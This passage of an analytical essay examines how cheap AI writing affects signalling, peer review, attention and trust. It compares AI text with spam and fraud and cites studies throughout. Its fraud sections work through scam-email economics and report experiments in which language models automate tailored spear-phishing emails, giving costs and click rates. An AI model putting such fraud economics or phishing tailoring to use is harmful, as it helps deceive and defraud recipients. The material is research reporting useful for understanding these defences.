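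A 2023 experiment supports both sides of this trade. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or a business idea, both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience in the field then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pitches were written with ChatGPT.

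The text was a weak guide for the evaluators even before AI, and AI made it slightly weaker. They gave a probability above 60 per cent to 36 per cent of the pitches by real experts and 32 per cent of those by people with no experience in the field. With ChatGPT, errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent on most of the researchers' measures, though the plain average of squared errors hardly changed. The evaluators were also willing to pay slightly more for outside evidence such as a background check, $39 instead of $37.

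For writers from countries where English is not a main language, however, ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues explain that the effect depends on whom AI helps more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 unaided and a non-expert's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's pitch and 3 to the non-expert's, both score 7 and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the non-expert's, the gap widens from 2 points to 4. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, perhaps because they knew the English terms of their trade and could spot ChatGPT's mistakes. Weak English had made their expertise harder to see, and AI partly corrected this. Premise 2 is false in such cases, since readers can learn more from the text than before.

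In science, too, the people who find writing in English hardest seem to have gained most from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers after they started using it. The increase was largest for scholars with Asian names, at 43 to 89 per cent depending on the archive and where they worked, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for scholars with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a rough guide to first language, and more papers do not necessarily mean more acceptances, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effort of writing had been holding some researchers back.

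The objection is weaker for job proposals. Galdin and Silbert scored grammar, tone and listed skills separately from tailoring. Before ChatGPT, employers paid extra for tailoring but not measurably more for good English alone, so they were not simply rewarding native speakers. People short of time could still lose out, and the simulation would not show it, because Galdin and Silbert infer ability partly from the effort people put into proposals. A skilled programmer who had no time to write them would count as less able in their model.

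How much anyone gains from losing the old filter also depends on what readers use instead. After the AI tool launched, the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. A first-time freelancer with weak English can now send a good proposal, but has no past reviews to show. Similarly, Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders.

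Reputation may not be a good replacement for proposals, even for employers who care only about skill. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation and country, explained about 3 per cent of the differences in the ability that proposals used to reveal. Relying on some of this information may also be unfair. At the same price and signalled ability, employers valued a worker from South Asia about $75 less than one from continental Europe, and the data cannot show how much of that gap was prejudice. But when Galdin and Silbert removed the signal from proposals in their simulation, hiring rates for groups like these changed much less than hiring rates by ability. Able workers within each group lost the most, because employers could no longer distinguish them from the rest.

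Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as the supervised work trial in Vaccari's model. A trial would let a newcomer with weak English demonstrate the skill itself. But it might take an afternoon, whereas writing a proposal on Freelancer.com used to take a minute and a half, so trials could exclude people with little time more often than written proposals did.

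## What happens when writing is cheap and attention is fixed

Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation once proposals had become less informative. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what would happen if readers of scientific papers also relied on reputation while writing kept getting easier. The result supports premise 3, that people check a smaller share of text as its volume grows, and part of premise 4, that unchecked text misleads readers or crowds out better text. This and the other mathematical models in this section show what follows from their assumptions, but we need separate evidence that the assumptions are true.

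### Ignore, check or trust

In Kuhle's model, an author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that any paper by that author is correct. Readers know ρ, but learn nothing else about a paper unless they check it. A correct result is worth *V* to a reader who uses it, and a wrong one does damage *D*. Checking a paper costs *c*, which stands for the value of whatever else the reader could have checked in that time. A reader can do one of three things with each paper:

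- ignore it, which is worth 0
- trust it without checking, which is worth ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D* on average
- check it and use it only if it is correct, which is worth ρ*V* − *c* on average.

Checking is better than ignoring when ρ is above *c*/*V*. It is better than trusting when the average damage it prevents, (1 − ρ)*D*, is greater than *c*, which happens when ρ is below 1 − *c*/*D*. Readers therefore ignore authors with reputations below *c*/*V*, trust those above 1 − *c*/*D*, and check the ones in between.

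Suppose *V* is 1, *D* is 2 and *c* is one third. If an author's reputation is 0.2, checking is worth −0.13, so readers ignore the paper. At 0.6, checking is worth 0.27 and trusting is worth −0.2, so they check it. At 0.9, trusting is worth 0.7 and checking is worth 0.57, so they use the paper unchecked.

### Halving the cost of writing

The cost of checking, *c*, rises when more papers compete for the same hours, even if each check takes as long as before. Kuhle's example keeps *V* at 1 and *D* at 2 and spreads reputations evenly between 0 and 1. Authors gain 1 from every paper they write and another 1 if readers use it. The first gain could come, for instance, from a longer publication list that helps them get a job. Authors therefore keep writing even if everybody ignores them, and all authors write more as writing gets easier.

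Which papers readers check then depends on one ratio: their total attention times the cost of writing, divided by the time it takes to check one paper. If the ratio is 1.5 or more, they can check everything. At a ratio of 0.79, *c* is one third, and readers check authors with reputations from 0.33 to 0.83. If the cost of writing roughly halves and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 0.41 and *c* rises to one half, so readers check only authors with reputations from 0.50 to 0.75. They now ignore an author with a reputation of 0.4 and accept one at 0.8 without checking, though they checked both before.

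The table shows the effect in a field whose readers have time to check 1,000 papers. The totals follow from Kuhle's assumptions but are not Kuhle's own.

| | Ratio 0.79 | Ratio 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputations that readers check | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Papers written | 1,842 | 3,462 |
| Papers checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Papers trusted unchecked | 421 | 1,231 |
| Papers ignored | 421 | 1,231 |
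| Correct papers among those ignored | 70 | 308 |
| Correct results used | 982 | 1,705 |
| Wrong results used | 35 | 154 |

The share of papers that readers check falls from 54 to 29 per cent. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does this share, and the two cut-offs meet at a reputation of two thirds. Readers then believe every paper by authors above that point without checking it and ignore all the others, so newcomers go unread however good their papers are.

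The share of wrong results among those readers use rises from 3.4 to 8.3 per cent, and would reach about 17 per cent if writing took no effort. In this sense the quality of information falls, as the argument predicts. But readers also use many more correct results, and the total value of what they use rises by about half, even though each wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The gain depends on two of Kuhle's assumptions, that authors who write more papers are right as often as before and that using a paper takes no attention beyond checking it. If AI made the additional papers less reliable, or if readers also needed time to absorb the papers they trust, the gain would shrink and could become a loss.

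Kuhle's result depends most on the assumption that readers have only reputation to go by before they check. In support, Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent referees the same paper under different names. When it listed only a Nobel laureate as author, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 65 per cent when it listed only a junior co-author. Reputation influences referees, but the experiment did not test whether it matters more when they have more papers to review. If newcomers' papers of a given quality did as well in crowded fields as in quiet ones, that would count against the model.

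There are already some signs that editors judge papers on more than reputation. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the journal have risen by 42 per cent since ChatGPT launched, mainly because of lower-quality AI-generated text. The journal's editors rejected the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. If editors can recognise a weak paper by skimming it, a newcomer with a strong paper still has a chance.

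### The race between writing and checking

Because only the ratio of writing effort to checking time matters, AI can also widen the range of authors whom readers check. If AI halves both, the ratio stays at 0.79 and readers check the same authors. If it halves writing effort but cuts checking time to a quarter, the ratio doubles to 1.58 and readers can check every paper, so unknown authors get read again and famous ones have to pass a check. Whether AI helps or harms newcomers therefore depends on premise 1, specifically on whether writing effort or checking time falls by the larger proportion. For formal proofs in Lean, checking time may already be falling more. Elsewhere, much depends on whether AI checks are reliable, and Kuhle's results on AI summaries and AI referees give reasons to doubt that they are.

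To make papers easier to check, Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence and assumptions and links each claim to its support. Authors have these links in mind while writing, but prose leaves many of them implicit, so every reviewer has to work them out again. With a blueprint, a reviewer could examine one claim without reconstructing the whole argument, attach an objection to it, and leave other claims to other reviewers.

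In Kuhle's model, a blueprint would help by making a paper take more work to write and less time to check. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper. If a blueprint takes ten hours to make and saves each checker two, it saves time overall once at least six people check the paper. With only four checkers, it would lose two hours. Ma expects AI to do much of the work of making blueprints, which would make an overall saving more likely but would also make plausible, empty blueprints easy to produce. Ma accepts that risk and argues that a false link between a claim and its evidence is at least easier to find in a diagram than in prose. Ma has built a prototype, but the saving in checking time is still a hypothesis.

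Blueprints also address only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. A reviewer must also judge whether the claims are new and important, which may be the larger burden with AI-written papers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Most such papers would pass a faster check of rigour, and reviewers would still have to judge their novelty and significance.

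### When good writers leave

In Kuhle's model, every author keeps writing, so AI text cannot crowd out good work by discouraging the people who produce it. The classic account of how that could happen is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a market for used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so all cars sell at the same price.

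At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of cars worth more than that withdraw. The average falls to 0.375, which is worth 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody sells a car.

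Readers give texts attention instead of money. Those who cannot tell good texts from bad give each one the attention an average text deserves. If AI adds a lot of poor text, the average falls, careful writers get less attention for the same work, and some of them stop. Akerlof pointed out that the losses from dishonest trade include the honest trade it drives away. By the same reasoning, the losses from slop would include good texts that nobody writes, as well as the time readers waste.

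This argument holds only if readers can't judge quality in advance and careful writers give up when they get too little attention. Akerlof listed buyer protections such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by going elsewhere, and practical reputation systems could let readers do the same to writers. Writers may also continue for reasons unrelated to readers, such as building a publication list, as in Kuhle's model. One could test the argument by checking whether careful writers on a site posted less after AI text arrived there. Freelancer.com showed no sign of such a collapse in the months after its AI tool launched, but employers there could still see workers' reputation scores, and a few months may be too short a time for good workers to leave.

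Bichler and Gopal apply similar reasoning to academic journals. Acceptance helps an author's career only as far as readers believe that accepted papers are real contributions. If reviewers let some junk through, acceptance is worth less, so some good authors stop submitting. Junk then makes up a larger share of what the journal accepts, which lowers the value of acceptance again. A journal can keep its good authors up to a certain amount of junk, but beyond that point their participation collapses suddenly. The collapse depends on reviewers accepting junk by mistake and on good authors responding to the journal's loss of credibility. A journal that kept both its standing and its good authors while accepting ever more junk would be evidence against this argument.

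### When reviewing becomes less accurate

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes how peer review can get into trouble when weaker authors start submitting, even if good authors don't leave. In one of its examples, a prestigious journal has room for a fifth of all papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own paper is, and they submit it if the reward for publication, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, they submit when they think their chance is above 20 per cent.

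When reviewers make mistakes, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them. The journal must then ask its best reviewers to review more papers or turn to less expert ones. Both lead to more mistakes, which attract still more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross's model of this cycle does not include AI, but AI could start the cycle by making papers easier to prepare. Authors would still have a reason to hold back, because submitting means giving up the chance to publish at once in a less selective journal.

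Kuhle describes this cycle as having a tipping point. In Bergstrom and Gross's main examples, though, the cycle amplifies a rise in submissions but doesn't cause a collapse. After a temporary surge, submissions return to their old level, but more slowly.

The cycle depends on reviewers becoming less accurate as submissions grow. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave a sample of its papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent of 166 papers in 2014 and 23.0 per cent of 882 papers in 2021, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold in between. In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

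Those experiments ended before ChatGPT. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed a decision at the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. Submissions rose from 489 to 11,663, but the estimated disagreement rate stayed between 20 and 25 per cent with no reliable trend. When the analysis was held to two reviewers per paper, disagreement did rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. Including withdrawn papers reduced that rise to 0.21 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

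These results are evidence against a simple link between the number of submissions and the accuracy of review, but they do not refute the cycle. NeurIPS recruited more reviewers as it grew, reaching more than 8,000 by 2021, so the work per reviewer may not have increased much. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision, so their agreement does not show that reviews are accurate. A better test would be to plant known errors in papers and check whether reviewers with heavier workloads miss more of them.

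### Does attention stay fixed?

The growth of NeurIPS shows that attention is not always fixed, since a conference can recruit some of its authors as reviewers. Journals seem to find this harder. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews, as one would expect if reviewers' time were limited.

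Achim argues that attention could even shrink. In Achim's model, a journal cannot see how good researchers are, so it asks strong ones for papers too ambitious for weak ones to imitate easily. When AI makes imitation easier, the journal has to ask for even more ambitious papers, just as keen applicants in the simplified version of Vaccari's model had to write ten pages. But ambitious papers also take longer to review, and eventually reviewers run out of time. The journal then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, and more of its reviewers' time goes to weak work. Reviewers who volunteer because they want to contribute to science find the task less worthwhile and offer fewer hours.

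Past some point, then, making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify, even if editors make the best possible use of their time. Achim's result depends on editors being unable to see quality directly. If they could, easier production would never reduce reviewers' time or verified knowledge. Better early screening would weaken the effect, which one could test in journals where editors' first impressions predict quality well. Even if verified knowledge falls, society may still gain overall, because researchers use fewer resources to produce their work.

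### When AI helps bad content most

In Kuhle's model, falling writing costs affect all authors alike. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume that they mainly benefit producers of low-quality content. In their model, AI can largely replace skilled people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. Cheaper AI therefore cuts the cost of low-quality content more than that of high-quality content.

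Two other features of the model make matters worse. A platform that earns money from advertising may promote bad content because it keeps people engaged. Readers also check too little, because those who expose a false item do the work while other readers share the benefit. Both this benefit to others and the harm from bad content are externalities. Zhang and Zhang call the outcome a "polluted information equilibrium", in which producers, readers and the platform each do what is best for themselves, but society does worse than it could.

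Zhang and Zhang tested the theory in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. In one comparison, cutting the price of AI from 1.4 to 0.6 raised the share of attention going to low-quality content from 57 to 95 per cent. Across the simulations, the price of AI correlated strongly with pollution (−0.77) but only weakly with welfare (0.17). They chose the settings themselves instead of estimating them from data, so the simulation can show how the mechanism works but not how large its effect is on the real internet. They also define low-quality content partly by the harm it does, so they assume much of what has to be shown to support premise 4.

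The assumption that AI can assist with good work but not produce it alone has become less plausible since 2025. AI can now solve major mathematical problems, and the AI agents' studies scored above human preprints on rigour. If AI cuts the cost of reliable content as much as that of unreliable content, cheaper AI no longer favours pollution in this model. One could test whether it does by comparing the fall in the cost of producing a sound study or an accurate news report with the fall in the cost of producing a bad one.

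More AI content may leave people better off even if it makes good work harder to find. In the model of *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), every additional AI item makes it slightly harder for everyone to find what they want, but competition also makes content cheaper. Cheaper AI lowers welfare only if the added difficulty is above a threshold. Applying this result to a real website would require estimating how much longer people search because of the AI content there and how much they benefit from that content.

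## The comparison with spam and fraud

Email went through a similar change long before LLMs. Sending an advertisement to a million people came to cost almost nothing, while each recipient still had to look at it and delete it. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put spam, or unsolicited bulk email, at 80 to 90 per cent of all email traffic in the years before 2012. People kept using email because mail providers filtered most of the spam out of their inboxes. A medium can therefore survive even when its messages take far more effort to read than to produce. The same defences might work on AI text, but only if it shares the features of spam that made them effective.

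### The cost to everyone else

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide. The "externality ratio", which divides the cost imposed on others by the gains to those who impose it, was therefore about 100 to 1.

Both figures are rough. The $200 million is revenue, so profits were smaller. The $20 billion would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology. Some spam was also welcome. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat spam that does not deceive as ordinary advertising, and argue that there is real demand for it.

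AI text at work probably has a far lower ratio of recipients' losses to the sender's gain than spam does. Suppose a sender saves an hour by using AI and each recipient loses 20 minutes. With one recipient, the loss is a third of the gain. The sender would have to email 300 people to reach spam's ratio of 100 to 1.

### What a spam message earned

Spammers do not publish sales figures, so for *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured sales by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to send spam. The researchers changed the links in some of the messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Nobody could buy anything there, so the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

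In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these messages. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, which would have brought in $2,731.88.

Sending spam is profitable if a message costs less to send than it earns on average. Here one message in 12.5 million led to a sale, and the average sale brought in about $98, so the break-even cost was $7.80 per million messages. Online pharmacies typically passed on about half the sale price to the spammer, who would then break even at $3.90 per million. Spam services reportedly charged just under $80 per million, about 20 times that amount. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, in which case their main cost was a few programmers' time.

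"Spamalytics" estimates that its measurements covered about 1.5 per cent of the Storm network, so the whole campaign might have earned $7,000 a day, and about $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. A widely quoted claim had put Storm's income at millions of dollars a day. The paper also warns against applying its sales rate to other campaigns, since 28 sales is a small sample and other products would sell differently.

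At $30 an hour, one second of a reader's time is worth 0.83 cents, over a thousand times what a message earned. The tiny break-even cost also explains the appeal of computational postage, which makes the sender's computer do a little work for each message, and of attention bonds, which are deposits the sender can lose if the recipient objects.

The same arithmetic limits what AI can add to mass advertising. At the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, writing a new 100-word message for each recipient would cost about $2,000 per million messages, compared with revenue of $7.80. Even with a model a hundred times cheaper, the writing would cost $20, so individually written messages would have to sell at least two and a half times as well to cover it. Having AI write one message to send to everybody would save almost nothing per recipient compared with having a person write it. AI makes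 a bigger difference when each message needs its own text, or when somebody has to answer the replies.

### How mail providers contained spam

Early spam filters blocked messages containing forbidden words, including some legitimate mail. Statistical filters, which the programmer Paul Graham popularised in 2002, compare how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose 80 per cent of a person's mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam are 4 to 1. If "pills" is 100 times more common in spam than in wanted mail, a message containing it has odds of 400 to 1. If the message also contains the name of the person's doctor, which is 50 times more common in wanted mail, the odds drop to 8 to 1. A filter that removes only messages with odds above 99 to 1 would deliver this one. The calculation wrongly assumes that words occur independently, but its results are often accurate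 enough for sorting mail. When users correct mistakes, the filter updates its word counts.

Spammers adapted to filters by varying the text of each message, as Storm's software did long before LLMs. Kanich and colleagues note that filtering also led spammers to send more messages. Filters therefore needed information about senders as well as the wording of messages.

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "from" line. Sender authentication lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, or add a cryptographic signature that the recipient's provider checks. This makes the bank's domain harder to forge and lets providers keep a record of each domain's sending history. It does not show that a sender is honest, because a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it.

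Large providers could also pool reports from their users. If a message goes to a million accounts and one reader in 1,000 reports it, a provider that blocks it after 20 reports will have shown it to about 20,000 people. Without pooling, the other 980,000 would each have had to recognise it as spam.

Providers also share information about sending computers through blocklists. During the Storm study, 81 per cent of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spamming instructions. For those added later, the median delay was an hour and a half.

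Together these defences worked very well at the big providers. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, while none reached a Hotmail inbox. These figures come from one campaign over a short period, so they can't be used to rank the providers. Many small domains appeared to have no effective protection. Where filters worked, a huge number of messages took up very little human attention. This is the exception to premise 3, and a filter that screened posts before they reached Stack Overflow's volunteers might have provided it there too.

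### Cutting off the money

Filters reduce the number of people who see spam, but a spammer can send more to make up for it. Blocking payments takes away the reason to send it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software to see who handled each step of the sale. Three banks processed the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

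Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. Spammers could rent new web servers immediately and buy domains in bulk for less than a dollar each, but opening a merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Someone could update the list of those banks with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks.

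Card companies and brand owners soon tried a different version. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods. A brand owner could make an undercover purchase, trace the seller's bank and complain to the card company, which could fine the bank. Banks typically held back a tenth of the revenue from risky merchants for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account was likely to forfeit that money.

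*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales programmes for two years to see what happened when their merchant accounts stopped working. After complaints, the next purchase went through the same bank in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent where nobody had complained. Software sellers suffered most. In six of 16 cases with complaints, no later purchase succeeded, compared with eight of 44 without. A member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed.

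Pharmacies mostly found other banks, and complaints did not make them more likely to stop selling. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser reported completing only about 10 per cent of orders after such a change. Other sellers replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones to give the brand owner less ground for complaint, or disguised payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. McCoy and colleagues attribute the greater success against software sellers partly to the persistence of the brand owner, which pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened.

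### Why scam emails are implausible

An advertiser who has made a sale only has to ship the goods, but a fraudster who gets a reply may have to exchange messages with the victim for weeks. Sending the first email therefore takes the fraudster very little work, and handling each reply takes much more. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses this difference to explain emails that offer a share of a stolen fortune. Just over half of the scam emails in one online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, although many readers associate the country with this scam.

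Herley argues that the implausible story filters out people who recognise the scam, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's conclusion that a more believable email would bring more replies and more victims, but less profit.

In Herley's model, a scammer makes a net gain *G* from a successful conversation and loses its cost, *C*, if it fails. A conversation is worth starting when *P* × *G* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*, where *P* is the chance of success. This means that *P* times the victim's payment must exceed the cost of the conversation. If a conversation costs $20 of the scammer's time and a victim pays $2,000, the target must have more than a 1 per cent chance of paying.

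AI can write the replies, which lowers *C*. If a conversation costs $1 instead of $20, the minimum chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The best first email may also change, as it does in an invented example where a victim still pays $2,000 and the scammer continues every conversation.

| | Implausible email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 15 |
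| Profit at $20 per conversation | $18,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit at $1 per conversation | $19,900 | $29,000 |

The implausible email is more profitable when each conversation costs the scammer $20, but lowering that cost to $1 makes the believable email more profitable. With the believable email, five more people lose money, and another 895 waste time on a conversation that they eventually abandon. Readers also can no longer rely on absurdity as a clue that an email is a scam.

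### How many more people become targets

One of Herley's calculations assumes that one person in 100 is a potential victim, that the gain from a victim is nine times the cost of a failed conversation, and that the scammer can see an imperfect sign of who is likely to pay. Ranking people by this sign places a random potential victim above a random other person 90 per cent of the time. The most profitable strategy is then to pursue 1.6 per cent of the population, which includes 34 per cent of the potential victims.

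If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to a tenth and nothing else changes, the scammer in the same model pursues about 18 per cent of the population, including 80 per cent of the potential victims. The number of victims rises 2.4-fold, while the number of people pursued without success rises about 13-fold. Most of the additional targets would lose time but not money.

The scammer's gains depend on victims remaining as common as before. If public warnings or competition from other scammers reduced the share of potential victims from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the best strategy would again reach only about a third of them. Scammers would also still have work to do that AI does not obviously make easier. Herley points out that criminals steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit people to move the money.

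AI does weaken one possible defence, though. Herley suggests that defenders could send scammers false leads, so that the scammers waste effort on people who will never pay. If software conducts the conversation, each false lead takes much less of the scammer's effort.

### Phishing experiments and fraud losses

In spear phishing, an attacker tailors an email to one person to get them to click a link or reveal information. This used to take a person's time for each target. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that, with LLMs, a fully automated tailored phishing attempt costs $0.34, compared with $0.25 for an ordinary one. At those costs, tailoring is worthwhile if the email succeeds at least 36 per cent more often than an ordinary one.

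Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found a much larger difference. They divided 101 people into four groups and recorded how many in each clicked a link. Twelve per cent of recipients clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 54 per cent for both emails tailored by human experts and fully automated AI emails. Adding human help to the AI raised the figure only to 56 per cent. Combining these rates with the earlier cost estimates gives about $2.08 per click for ordinary phishing and $0.63 for automated spear phishing.

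With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The experiment is good evidence that tailoring works, but it is too small to show that AI and human experts are equally persuasive. A click is also only the first step of a fraud. In a later test that Reuters ran with Heiding in 2025, about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing emails. The two experiments used different people and emails, so the lower rate does not mean that AI phishing became less effective.

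Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51 per cent of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025. For emails that impersonate an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, the share was 14 per cent. The estimates rely on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes. If the estimates are roughly right, AI was used less in the kind of fraud that needs the most tailoring, even though it should save the most work there. Fraudsters who send only a few careful emails may have little reason to automate them. The estimates don't measure how often AI continued the conversation after someone replied.

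Official loss figures don't clearly show a jump due to AI either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $3.5 billion in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses grew by an average of 43 per cent a year in the three years before ChatGPT became widely available and 27 per cent a year in the two years after. The totals cover only crimes that victims reported, and they include many that involve no persuasive text. Without AI, losses might have grown more slowly still, but the faster growth before ChatGPT makes it hard to attribute the whole recent increase to AI.

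### Where AI text differs from spam

Most spam repeated the same offer millions of times. Few recipients wanted it, and it earned money only if somebody bought something. AI-written fraud shares the last two features, but it can be as varied as personal correspondence. Ordinary AI text often has none of these features. A colleague's report, a job application or a scientific paper may exist in only one version, its author may mean well, and it may be worth reading.

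Statistical filters rely on differences between wanted and unwanted mail. The word "pills" was a useful clue because the recipient's friends seldom wrote about pills. A useless report on a supplier contains mostly the same words as a useful one, so counting words won't separate them. A filter could look for signs of AI instead, but it would block the engineer's carefully checked note on the pump failure along with the reports that nobody had read.

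Filtering mistakes also do more harm when much of the material is valuable. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of wanted messages. In a mailbox where nine messages in ten are spam, it blocks one wanted message for every 1,000 messages that arrive. If 500 of 1,000 job applications deserve a reading, the same error rate blocks five of them, and each of those applicants may miss out on a job. A mailbox owner can check the junk folder for a missing message, but an applicant usually never learns that a filter rejected the application.

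Filters that judge the sender's intention are more promising against fraud. Heiding and colleagues also asked language models to identify the intention behind emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected well over 90 per cent of the phishing emails, including some that people had taken for harmless, with few false positives. This approach depends on the sender having a bad intention, so it would not catch the unread twelve-page report that the analyst forwards to answer the manager's question.

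Pooled reports can also work against AI-generated text if providers group them by sender instead of by message. An account that sends everyone a different message can still draw twenty complaints, even if no single message ever does. Stack Overflow's moderators did something similar in 2022 when they sanctioned users instead of judging posts one by one. Fraudsters can respond by opening new accounts, so this defence also requires making accounts harder to open. Grouping reports by message still works when many people receive the same text, such as the supplier report that went to 100 colleagues, because the first person to read it could warn the others.

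Sender authentication works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the text. It remains useful against fraudsters who use AI to imitate a bank's style, because they still can't sign an email with the bank's key. It seldom helps readers with AI text sent in good faith, because they usually know which colleague sent a report and want to know whether that colleague read it.

Cutting off payments can also work against AI text that earns money through a few firms. A website that publishes thousands of unread AI articles to attract advertising depends on advertising networks much as spammers depended on banks, and a network could stop paying it. Fraud has become harder to stop this way. In 2012, McCoy and colleagues found that software sellers who tried Bitcoin after losing their banks could not stay in business. By 2024, however, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $9.3 billion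 of the losses the FBI recorded.

Many senders of AI text are not paid for it. A researcher who produces more papers may get a promotion, and an applicant may get an interview. To remove these rewards, the employers who count papers or read applications would have to change how they judge people. The parent who sent the tutor 3,000 words wanted only to discuss a son's progress. That email came from a genuine address, went to one person and advertised nothing, so blocking it as spam would have been a mistake.

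## Readers who have a duty to respond

The tutor could hardly delete the parent's 3,000-word email unread, because the parent was a client. Other readers have even less choice. A judge has to rule on every case that reaches the court, a public agency has to answer valid requests for its records, and maintainers of widely used software have to find out whether a reported security flaw is real. Unlike the readers in Kuhle's model, who could ignore an author with a poor reputation, they have to deal with unknown and unreliable senders too.

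A duty to respond greatly increases the time lost to unwanted text. Skipping 1,000 forum posts at ten seconds each takes less than three hours, while someone who has to assess 1,000 reports at four hours each loses about two years of working time. Unfinished work also piles up. A team that can handle ten reports a week but receives twelve will have a backlog of 104 reports after a year.

### Invented flaws at curl

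The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones, cars and games consoles. In April 2019, the project began paying bounties to people who reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. In most years, more than 15 per cent of the reports described a real vulnerability.

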